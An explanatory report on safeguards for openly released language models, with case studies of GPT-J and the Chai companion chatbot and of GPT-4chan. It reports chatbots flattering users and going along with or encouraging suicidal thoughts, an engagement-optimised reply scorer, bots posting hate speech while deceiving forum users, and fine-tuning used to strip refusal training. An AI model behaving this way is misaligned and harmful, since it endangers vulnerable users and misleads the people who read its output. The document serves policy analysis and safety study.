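# Safeguards and Warnings for Openly Released Language Models

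## What open release means and who takes part in it

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access to them. Others publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and alter, and these are usually called open-weight models. Open release lets outside researchers study how a powerful system works internally, and it lets a clinic or a bank use one without sending its records to another company. It also gives anyone access to models that can write hate speech, encourage self-harm or help someone break into a computer, and a developer who regrets the release cannot recall the files. Developers, hosting sites and legislators have responded with measures that range from putting a warning on the download page to removing dangerous material from the text a model learns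 from. How well these measures work depends on what the download contains and who handles it afterwards.

### Inside a model and around it

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets their values by running the model through many examples, according to a report by NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications and information policy. A 2023 executive order called for the report.

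A developer begins by training a base model on a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. A base model only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Further training on sample requests and good replies turns it into an instruction-trained model, which most people know as a chatbot. Refusal training usually happens at this stage, using samples that pair a harmful request with a reply that declines it. Further training of a finished model on new data is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from nothing. A university can use fine-tuning to teach a model a language that the developer neglected, but someone else can use it to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

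An external filter is a separate program that screens the prompt before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. Because refusal training changes the model's weights and a filter does not, only the effects of refusal training are included when the weights are shared.

When a user reaches a model through an API, the model runs on its provider's servers and the user's software exchanges text with it over the internet. If the user asks for a page of jokes degrading a religious minority, a filter may block the request immediately. If the request passes, the model's refusal training will probably lead it to decline politely, and if the model complies, a second filter can catch the answer. The request is tied to an account, which the provider can suspend. The provider can also keep a record of the request and retrain the model if too many such requests succeed. These safeguards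 can still fail. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cited tests in which sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time.

Suppose the same user has downloaded the weights and runs the model at home. The prompt never leaves the machine, so no provider sees it, and no filter screens it unless the user has installed one. The refusal training is still present, so the model may well refuse at first. But the user can fine-tune it until it complies, or download a copy that someone else has already altered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The U.S. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese model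 at a few thousand dollars of computing.

### Degrees of release

A developer can keep a model in-house, publish it in full, or choose an arrangement in between. It can offer the model through a chat website or an API, and can also let API customers fine-tune it. It can give the weights to a few vetted researchers. Under gated access, people may download the weights only after they identify themselves, accept terms or win approval. A more open release lets anyone download the weights, with or without a licence that restricts their use. The most open releases also include the training data and the code. In a staged release, the developer moves through this range gradually and makes a new decision at each stage.

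*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public, because people can then copy and alter them without the developer seeing it. A hosting site can delete the files, but people who already have copies can still share them. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party is in control.

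A model can go from API-only access to open release within two weeks. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI opened its Kimi K3.1 Pro to API customers on October 23, 2026. Willison (2026) noted the same day, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the company had promised the weights by November 4. They came out on that date, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Moonshot could have changed or withdrawn the model for everyone during those twelve days, but once the weights were out it could do so only on its own servers.

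Not everyone can use a model once it is published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on money, equipment and skill. The paper estimates that running Meta's large Llama 3.1 405B model locally took at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000 in total, even in a compressed form. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. Users without the hardware can rent it or use a company that runs the open model as a service. That company can filter and log much as the owner of a closed model does, but only for its own customers.

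"Open-weight" is a narrower claim than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also published a definition for AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. It also requires the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the required data information, although it also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

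Two consequences matter for safety. First, outsiders usually cannot find out how much abusive text a model was trained on. Second, a model falls outside the definition if its licence forbids hateful uses or if people must apply to download it, no matter how much else the developer has published. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argue that governance should focus on the weights, because people need them to repurpose a model and licence terms are often hard to enforce.

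### Three kinds of harm

The page of degrading jokes is offensive content, which is text that harms people who read it. How much harm it does depends on the reader and the setting. A moderation team may want the page to help train an abuse detector, but a teenager using a homework app does not want to come across it.

A reply that contains no offensive words and wouldn't trouble a contented person can still harm someone in despair. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot at the time, and outside evaluators then found that it was excessively sycophantic, or too quick to flatter and agree, and that it encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month, which OpenAI cannot roll back.

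Dangerous assistance harms a third party rather than the reader of the text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an example. Browser makers often publish the fix for a security flaw in their source code some time before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers gave fixes of this kind for the Firefox browser to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model produced working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed a single click from the victim.

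A measure that helps with one of these may do nothing for another. A content warning lets a reader avoid abuse, but it is more likely to attract than deter someone looking for attack code. A filter built to catch slurs will miss both a gentle sentence that agrees with a suicidal user and the Firefox attack, which looks like ordinary programming. A crisis-line message helps only the vulnerable user, and only if whoever runs the chatbot has included it.

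Results from filtering training data are similarly uneven. Casper and colleagues review experiments in which developers removed material before training, and conclude that removing a whole scientific domain can build a durable safeguard into a model, with the best results so far on biological risks. Removing toxic text does not have that effect. A plausible reason is that abuse requires very little knowledge. A model that has learned ordinary English already has most of what it needs, and brief fine-tuning supplies the rest, while virology is a large body of facts that somebody would have to put back. Results are mixed even for scientific knowledge, since one attempt on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering is harder still for computer security, because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it.

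### Who handles a model

An open model can involve five roles. The developer trains it, a modifier alters it, a distributor hosts the files, a deployer offers it to others as a service, and a user types the prompts. One party can hold several roles. A company that sells API access to its own closed model is both developer and deployer, so people know where to send complaints. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model and chats with it at home is both modifier and user, and can do this without anyone else knowing.

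When businesses use open models, the roles tend to be divided among different parties. The rental platform Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Alibaba is the developer, Airbnb is the modifier and deployer, and the guests and hosts who consult Airbnb's assistant are the users. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day, and Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. If the assistant gave a distressed guest terrible advice, Alibaba would have no customer relationship through which to hear of it.

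The chain can be longer than that. The best-known distributor, the website Hugging Face, hosts more than 3 million public models, and people have derived more than 170,000 models from Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news account of the site's autumn survey. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. It also describes break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a security-testing tool that ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. At least two parties, the tool's makers and the attacker, stood between the people who trained that model and the institutions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety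 Report 2026* that it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone has modified an open model for a harmful purpose.

### Capability and use in late 2026

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months. Raschka measures the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a composite of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These numbers grow by one each day until a better open model arrives (Kimi's was 64 on the day of its release), and they exclude models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

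The gap also varies by skill. Epoch AI put it at 4 months on average in May 2026, but at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October. A 2024 Epoch report estimated 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

Open models are widely used, but their use is hard to count because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines leaves no sales record with the developer. In a developer survey that Mozilla published, 79 percent of respondents used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, eight of the ten most heavily used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers have made a deliberate effort to choose among models, so its rankings probably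 overstate the open share of overall AI use.

### Marginal risk

Many capable models are already in circulation, so the harm a new model could do is a poor guide to the harm its release would add. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with public weights than without them and exceeds what search engines, other ordinary technology and less capable models already make possible. The risk must also go beyond that from weights that are already public, since nobody can withdraw those.

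By this standard, a single page of degrading jokes adds almost nothing, because people have always been able to write them, though a model that writes a million pages overnight may add more. Attack code is a harder case. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The capability already existed, but the public had not had it, and the comparison has to be with what people could use.

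The idea is easy to misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. But it also observes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such a baseline, and that a comparison on release day cannot show what later fine-tuning will make possible. Small increases in risk also accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 5 percent over the one before, the total would have grown by 63 percent, though every developer could call its own contribution minor. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem, and developers and their critics still dispute how much it should matter. NTIA also notes that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the findings that would justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

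## GPT-J and the Chai chatbot: what a warning on a model card can do

The simplest safeguard for an open-weight model is a written warning, and GPT-J came with little else. EleutherAI, a research collective, released this six-billion-parameter base model in 2021. GPT-J had no refusal training, and its Apache 2.0 licence allowed almost any use. EleutherAI put its warnings on the model card, the page visitors to Hugging Face see beside the download.

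The model card for EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* (2021) dates from August 5, 2021, according to its file history. In the version used until March 2023, EleutherAI explained that GPT-J was trained on the Pile, a text collection known to contain profanity and lewd or abrasive language, so it might write "socially unacceptable text." Offensive output could appear without warning, so EleutherAI recommended that a person select or filter the output before releasing it. A novelist can do this by reading a draft before publishing it, but the operator of a live chat service can't, because replies go out within seconds to thousands of people at once.

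On March 29, 2023, EleutherAI added a much firmer warning to GPT-J's model card. It described the model as unfit for deployment "without fine-tuning, supervision, and/or moderation" and ruled out human-facing use. The day before, a Belgian newspaper had linked a chatbot built on GPT-J to a man's death. The edit note reads only "updated the use section", so the timing suggests, but does not prove, that the newspaper report prompted the warning.

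### DialoGPT and the missing decoder

Microsoft had tried something stronger in November 2019, when it published a chat model with a warning and left out a part that people needed to run it. In *DialoGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained the model on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. They first removed replies that matched a long list of offensive phrases and skipped many forums where they expected offensive material. The model still occasionally produced toxic replies. They warned that DialoGPT tended to agree with unethical, biased or offensive statements, and sometimes disagreed with decent ones.

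The missing part was the decoding code. A language model's weights yield only a probability for each possible next piece of text. Decoding code picks a piece, adds it to the reply and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. Microsoft said in the project's notes that it was withholding this code because of the toxic replies and was working on a decoding method to prevent them. Meanwhile, it let invited people try a demonstration with toxicity controls.

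Withholding the decoding script delayed people by about two months at most. By January 6, 2020, the same notes linked to several decoding scripts that outsiders had written. The project page, Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019), directs readers to a ten-line script from Hugging Face's team. Microsoft based DialoGPT on OpenAI's GPT-2, and the files of both models load in exactly the same way, so anyone who could run GPT-2 already had most of what they needed to run DialoGPT. Withholding a component works only if other people would find it hard to rebuild, and the decoding script was easy to rebuild. The toxicity controls, which were the harder part, stayed with Microsoft.

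### From GPT-J to the Chai app

Chai is an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. On March 28, 2023, the newspaper La Libre reported that a Belgian man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a Chai character called Eliza. The same day, it published Lovens's (2023) interview with an AI specialist, *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*. The man, a father of two, had become increasingly anxious about the climate. According to the news agency Belga's summary, *We will live as one in heaven*, the chatbot almost always followed his reasoning and did not try to dissuade him when he shared suicidal thoughts.

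Most of the path from EleutherAI's model to this man's phone is well documented. Someone using the name hakurei fine-tuned GPT-J. In *Lit-6B*, hakurei describes the training material as two gigabytes of light novels, erotica and annotated literature. Chai's developers then used that model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Chai, names GPT-J fine-tuned on literature as the company's chatbot and links to hakurei's files. The developers had found that training on ordinary conversations made the replies bland. Chai's founders also confirmed to a reporter for Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) that the model came from GPT-J. Chat logs, which the man's widow found and gave to La Libre, document his use of the app.

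The exact version he talked to is unknown. Chai had changed its model repeatedly, and it ran experiments that gave different groups of users different systems. In some of those systems, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, a second, smaller model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Chai trained the scoring model on its users' past conversations. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back and as bad if the conversation ended there. The best version of the scoring model raised the share of new users still active after thirty days by 30 percent, compared with a chatbot without one.

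Irvine and colleagues judged their chatbots by conversation length, how often users asked for a different reply, star ratings and how many users came back. A chatbot might score well on all of these measures while its user is in danger. Judged by conversation length, a reply that persuades a desperate person to close the app and phone a friend is a bad reply.

Thomas Rialan, one of the founders, told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai had done all the work of making it more emotional, fun and engaging. His account is fairly credible because a company gains little by saying this, although he doesn't mention hakurei. Fiction training may have mattered too, since a model that has learned to continue novels can plausibly continue a conversation about sacrifice as a novel would.

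### Cause, and what Chai changed

None of this establishes that the chatbot caused the man's death. His widow is convinced that he would be alive without it, and Belga reports that his psychiatrist agrees. The psychiatrist's opinion deserves weight, but the widow said she had worried about her husband's mental state before the intense conversations began, and De Standaard's *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) mentions a history of psychological difficulties. Only short excerpts from the six weeks of conversations are public, and these reports cite no inquest or court finding. The logs, as La Libre described them, support the narrower claim that an app advertised as a source of friends went along with a man's suicidal thoughts and did not direct him to help.

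De Standaard's own test is better evidence about the app because it doesn't depend on one family's tragedy. Its reporters created a Chai character and wrote to it as a depressed person. The character tried to cheer them up a few times and then encouraged suicide. The app never suggested a helpline. It did have a filter for sexually explicit content, which users could turn off, so Chai already knew how to screen conversations.

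Chai added a crisis message beneath the chatbot's replies within days of hearing from the press. Vice then tried the updated app and found that the chatbot still supplied dangerous information when a reporter explicitly asked for help with suicide. Three years later, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, found that Chai and two other companion services did not direct users to crisis support over self-harm. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the interim findings on Chai to March 23, 2026. Either Chai had dropped its message by then, or the message did not appear when it should have. Chai has since stopped offering free chats and requires a subscription.

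### Whom the warning reached

Of the people involved, hakurei was best placed to read EleutherAI's card, having worked directly from GPT-J. But hakurei's own card for Lit-6B suggests entertainment and writing as uses and contains no warning, so a developer who started from that model could miss EleutherAI's cautions entirely. Chai's engineers knew that their model came from GPT-J, and their paper cites its code repository, but it is unknown whether they read the card. The man had installed an app and had no reason to look for the card, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the app displayed the warning.

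Reading the model card might not have helped much. Before the March 2023 edit, the card warned of lewd and abrasive language, but the published excerpts from Eliza are affectionate and include a promise to stay with the man forever. Microsoft's 2019 warning about a model that agrees with harmful statements is much closer to what La Libre described, and it predates GPT-J's card by almost two years.

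The later wording has a different weakness. Chai had fine-tuned its model, so under "and/or" it could argue that it had met the condition for deployment. But the next sentence on the card excludes all human-facing use, which would rule out even a carefully supervised chatbot. A developer has to guess which sentence EleutherAI meant seriously, and the licence gave EleutherAI no way to enforce either.

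EleutherAI also had no control over what people did with the model. Chai published anonymised conversations for researchers in March 2023, but EleutherAI could not watch the app's chats as they happened or step in when one went wrong. Nor could it stop another modifier from using GPT-J to build GPT-4chan, a model trained on hate speech. Chai, by contrast, collected tens of millions of partial conversations to train its scoring model, and it could change the app for every user at once, as it did when it added the crisis message. It could make the app safer without anyone recalling GPT-J. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's secretary of state for digitalisation, called for clarity about who was responsible, and said that using a technology does not release content publishers from their own responsibilities. In this case, most of the practical responsibility falls on the deployer.

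### What makes a warning usable

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The card they designed is closer to a test report than to a warning label. It identifies the model, its intended uses, and the uses its makers consider out of scope. It describes the training and evaluation data, and names the groups of people and the conditions for which performance might vary. It then gives separate results for each, so that readers can see when a model does well on average but badly for one group. It ends with ethical considerations and further recommendations.

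Current cards often fall short of this. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) object to the common statement that a model "may generate harmful content". The statement is true of nearly every language model, so it doesn't help anyone choose between models or decide what to build around one. To act on a warning, a deployer needs to know which failure occurred, how often and under what test conditions, and which uses it rules out.

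For a chat model, a usable version might read as follows. The model and all the figures are invented.

> In long conversations, this model often agrees with a user who expresses a wish to die. We ran 400 scripted conversations in English, each 30 messages long, in which the user grew steadily more hopeless. We used the default settings and no external filter. The model endorsed the wish in 92 conversations (23 percent), nearly always after the fifteenth message, and suggested outside help in 31. When the user expressed the same wish in a single message, the model endorsed it in 8 of 400 trials (2 percent). This model is not suitable for companionship or counselling unless a separate filter detects crisis language and takes over the reply. These results do not carry over to fine-tuned copies, which need to be tested separately.

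Engineers at a company like Chai could see from the gap between 2 and 23 percent that a quick check with single questions would miss the problem, and they would know to look at the fifteenth message. They could run the same script on their own version and compare. The warning also makes inaction harder to excuse, since a deployer who has read it can't plausibly call the failure a surprise.

Precise warnings take work, because someone has to write the scripts and read the transcripts. A developer that publishes a 23 percent failure rate also looks worse than a competitor that never ran the test. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this incentive to disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms. For dangerous assistance, a precise warning can also help attackers. A card that lists exactly which kinds of attack code a model writes well is useful to defenders, but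 it also shows attackers what they can use the model for, so some of those results may belong in a private report.

Chae and colleagues offer a template with many of these elements. It has entries for what a model does when a user makes a harmful request directly, rephrases it, wraps it in a story or works up to it over several messages, and for the size of the test set, who judged the answers and when. For self-harm, there are separate entries on refusing to describe methods, responding supportively to crisis language and suggesting emergency help. Chae and colleagues also tell anyone who fine-tunes a model to update or replace the card, because safety properties do not automatically carry over to the new version. If hakurei had followed that instruction, Chai's engineers would have found some warning on the page they started from. But the template is voluntary, and someone who drops a short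 warning when modifying a model may well drop a long form too.

### How common warnings are, and whether they work

Chae and colleagues also examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

| What the model came with | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
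| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The 75.2 percent figure is probably too high, because the survey identified safety content by searching for keywords, some of which are very broad. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, the two most common categories in the results. A card that describes a model's coding capabilities could therefore be counted under both. "Synthetic" counts towards obscene and abusive content, although on a model card it usually refers to training data. The use-policy figure may be too low. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the survey left it out because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen makes up 19.2 percent of the sample, so counting the policy would bring the share to about 40 percent. Leaving it out is defensible, because users can easily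 miss a policy that the download page doesn't mention.

More popular models did not have fuller safety documentation, as download counts explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many safety keywords a card contained. The developer mattered much more, with Meta and Google using many of these terms and Qwen few. All 500 models are heavily downloaded, so their documentation may still differ from that of the obscure models that make up most of the site. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a large audience will by itself push developers to document risks.

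Liang and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in an earlier and much larger study. They analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation far less often than the section on training. In an experiment, they also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and weekly downloads rose moderately afterwards. This suggests that people notice documentation, or at least that it makes a model easier to find and adopt. It is not evidence that users become more careful, and a card that attracts more users without changing their behaviour could increase the total harm.

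There is little evidence on whether warnings change what developers or users do. Chae and colleagues list the effect of better documentation on misuse as a question for future research. They also discuss an objection from consumer law, where required disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform the people they are meant for. They reply that readers of model cards have more technical skill than ordinary consumers. That is true, but the Chai case suggests that a warning's effect depends on more than its readers' skill. Chai's engineers were skilled enough to run controlled experiments on groups of 10,000 users, and they used those experiments to find out what kept people talking.

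Chae and colleagues propose tracking misuse rates over time for well and poorly documented models, and running controlled experiments on developers. The experiments would be easier to interpret, because model developers who write careful cards probably take other precautions too, and those could also affect misuse rates. Researchers could give two groups of developers the same chat model and assignment, with a vague warning for one group and a specific warning for the other, and count how many in each group add a crisis filter before launch.

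## GPT-4chan: releasing a model trained on hate speech

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J that he called "the most horrible model on the internet." He had fine-tuned it on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. Kilcher trained the model, let it post to people who did not know a program was writing, and made the weights available to anyone. One can consistently defend one of these acts and condemn another, as several of his critics did, but people who argued about GPT-4chan often did not distinguish between them.

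### Training, posting and publishing

Kilcher took the posts from a dataset that Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues had released with *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020). It contains 134.5 million posts from more than 3.3 million /pol/ threads, written between June 2016 and November 2019. They released it partly so that others could train classifiers to detect hate speech. 4chan does not keep old threads, so Kilcher would have needed years to collect as many posts himself.

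Kilcher then wrote bots that posted the model's output on /pol/, where every user is anonymous. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes 'Hate Speech Machine'* (2022), nine bots posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours, which Kilcher put at more than 10 percent of the board's posts that day. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) recounts that after users worked out what was happening, he adjusted the bots and sent them back. The bots' total passed 30,000 posts.

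Users first noticed the high volume of posts. The posts all appeared to come from the Seychelles, because Kilcher had disguised his location, and some users suspected a government agent or a team of people. Users finally recognized the bots by their empty posts, according to *'This breaches every principle of human research ethics'* (Mellor, 2022). People on /pol/ often post a picture with no text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but could not add the picture. After Kilcher shut the bots down, users went on accusing each other of being bots.

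On June 3 he revealed all this in a video and published the weights on Hugging Face. He also set up a website where anyone could try the model and shared code for running it on a server, according to Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient (2022). He withheld the code for the bots, which he described as the hard part of the engineering (The Verge, *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan's pile o' bile with entirely predictable results*, 2022).

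The model card was blunter than GPT-J's. It listed the kinds of hate speech the model was very likely to produce, and advised strongly against real-world use without "explicit and strict limitations on the scope, impact, and duration". This condition did not mention telling readers that they were talking to a machine, and Kilcher could claim to have met it, since he told Vice that he had limited the time and number of the bots' posts.

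### Hugging Face's four days

Gorwa and Veale (2024) note in *Moderating model marketplaces* that Hugging Face had no content policy for a case like GPT-4chan. They explain that a policy would have been hard to write because, while a host can judge a hateful post by reading it, a model is a tool as well as a store of content, and much of the harm depends on how people later use it.

The staff worked out their response publicly on the model's discussion page. Three days after the release, chief executive Clément Delangue called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but let the model stay, provided that the card and video clearly warned about its problems and the page's built-in demo stayed off. In the same thread, titled *Decision to Post* and opened by a graduate student posting as KCramer, another commenter pointed out that the demo was less dangerous than the weights. A person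 using a demo gets one reply at a time, while someone with the weights can generate and post text automatically.

On June 7 Hugging Face rushed out a gating feature it had been developing and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it disabled downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times.

Kilcher, posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, offered to accept warnings, registration or any other terms. Hugging Face replied that it could find no licence or access control that would ensure research-only use, and blocked the model indefinitely. A staff member said the company had hoped to settle the matter with Kilcher by changing the page. When time ran out, the company put its concern about spreading racist and sexist content ahead of its commitment to open research.

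The wording of any conditions was also in dispute. The notice that replaced the download defined misuse as generating harmful content on websites that prohibit bots. Kilcher objected to making misuse depend on other websites' terms of service. His objection was reasonable, because the notice, read literally, did not cover hate speech on a site that allows bots.

### Which act the critics meant

Few critics objected to the training. Kathryn Cramer, the student who opened the thread, could understand building a model from 4chan data and comparing it with others. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, saw nothing wrong with making such a model and testing how it behaves. But Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that nothing good could come of the project. Kilcher told The Verge that if he had to criticise anything, it would mostly be the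 decision to start the project.

One objection to the bots came from medical ethics, which requires that people in an experiment know about it and consent, or that an ethics board approve the deception beforehand. Kilcher experimented on the users of /pol/, who in Oakden-Rayner's view included teenagers, without their consent or a board's approval. He replied that he was not an academic and that this was a prank, but he could have wronged people even if no board had authority over him. The prank defence is also incomplete, because messages on Kilcher's Discord server indicate that he first planned to write a paper on the results, according to The Gradient, and he logged the bots' exchanges and offered the logs to researchers.

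His better reply was that readers of /pol/ expect bots and vile language, so his posts made no real difference to them. This is fairly persuasive about the content, but it does not excuse the deception. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, countered that the bots had amplified the board's echo chamber and that it was "not impossible" they had pushed somebody over the edge. Nobody can rule that out or estimate how likely it is, but human users wrote most of what that person would have read.

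Oakden-Rayner worried most about the publication of the weights. Arthur Holland Michel, an AI researcher who writes for the Red Cross, explained to Vice that one person had posted 30,000 comments in a few days, and that a coordinated group with the same model could do far more.

### The Liang and Reich statement

On June 21, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. It had 360 signatories by July 5. Its argument has four premises:

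1. Language models can cause significant harm, and AI researchers have no shared norms for developing and deploying them.
2. Even without such norms, researchers should condemn practices that are clearly irresponsible.
3. Training a model on toxic speech can be reasonable, for example to detect or understand it.
4. Kilcher's deployment had no reasonable justification. His bots posted hateful text in bulk on a board with links to white-supremacist violence, and he did not tell readers that a program wrote it.

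The statement's argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is about the bots. The statement mentions the model's release but gives no argument for withholding the weights, so a researcher who wanted GPT-4chan to stay online could have signed it. Vee nevertheless describes the statement as censuring the release. The fourth premise is well supported, because none of the research uses that Kilcher or Hugging Face put forward required Kilcher to deceive anyone.

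Vee questions the second premise by asking who belongs to the "AI community" on whose behalf the signatories wrote. Most signatories came from universities and established companies, but they were addressing perhaps millions of people who work with free tools and answer to neither. Cramer argued that Kilcher had chosen GPT-J because OpenAI would have banned him for trying this with GPT-3, its closed model. No employer or ethics board oversaw the project either, so public censure was one of the few sanctions left.

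Vee also asks whether the researchers who collected the posts, Hugging Face and the makers of the underlying tools share the blame. They all made GPT-4chan easier to build. But only Kilcher decided to run the bots, and he could have stopped them at any time.

### The demand for a concrete harm

Kilcher challenged his critics to name an actual harm that came from the model's availability and would have been impossible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple database of swear words. He argued that a release is blameworthy only if it carries marginal risk, and that nobody had shown any.

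The first step is sound, but Kilcher applied the standard too strictly, because a release can also add risk by making a familiar kind of abuse easier. Kurenkov argued that GPT-4chan spared would-be abusers the work of training a model, which Kilcher had done in a project that took about three months. Kilcher conceded that the effect was "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant, because most websites require a login, 4chan had blocked him, and he found it hard to make the model say anything targeted. Those are good reasons to doubt that GPT-4chan would suit a campaign against a particular person, but weaker reasons to doubt that it could help someone flood a forum, since Kilcher had just done that alone.

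The second step came far too early, since Kilcher issued his challenge within days of the release. Kurenkov compared this to publishing a malware toolkit and calling it harmless because nobody has reported an attack yet. Keyes told Vice that the harm was obviously foreseeable. Foreseeability is the right test when a developer must decide before any evidence exists, though a foreseeable harm can still be small.

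None of the contemporary accounts identifies a harassment campaign that used the downloaded weights. This is only weak evidence of safety, because readers can rarely tell which model generated an anonymous post. Kurenkov's claim that the 1,400 downloads were clearly not the work of academics is also weakly supported. The Gradient records harm to one named person, Oakden-Rayner, who received transphobic and other hateful messages from people, not the model, after criticising Kilcher. Kilcher condemned the messages.

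### Research on hate speech

Kilcher's defenders also pointed to the model's research value. Software that detects hate speech learns from examples, and a model that writes hate speech can supply more of them. Kurenkov lists four earlier projects of this kind, none of which released a model trained to generate hate speech.

In *4chan & 8chan embeddings*, Voué, De Smedt and De Pauw (2020) shared a much less risky resource, word embeddings built from more than 30 million messages. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that record which words appear in similar contexts. They can help a filter recognise unfamiliar slang but cannot generate posts.

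Some research needs a full model. The developer of frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a newer model trained on the same /pol/ dataset, has built a tool that reads the model's internal numbers and makes hate speech less likely as it generates text. The tool is meant to leave ordinary swearing alone, but its documentation, *Yotsuba SASA hate speech*, warns that it may miss coded language and mistake legitimate political discussion for hate. A researcher could not do this work through a chat window. That is a good argument for giving the weights to researchers, but not to everyone else.

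### What the TruthfulQA score measured

In his video, Kilcher said that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably" produced a more truthful model. He was referring to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, many about things people commonly get wrong. The benchmark has a multiple-choice version and a version in which the model writes its own answers.

GPT-4chan beat GPT-J and GPT-3, but The Gradient points out that all three did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. GPT-4chan scored 22.5 percent, and guessing would score 22.6 percent.

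A model can do worse than chance if it has learned popular misconceptions and keeps choosing them. If further training makes it forget some of them, its answers become more random and its score goes up. Kurenkov thinks this is probably what happened, and argues that training GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score too. In the written version, an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so an irrelevant insult could pass. Neither version tests whether a model is honest, in the sense that its statements match what it has learned to be true.

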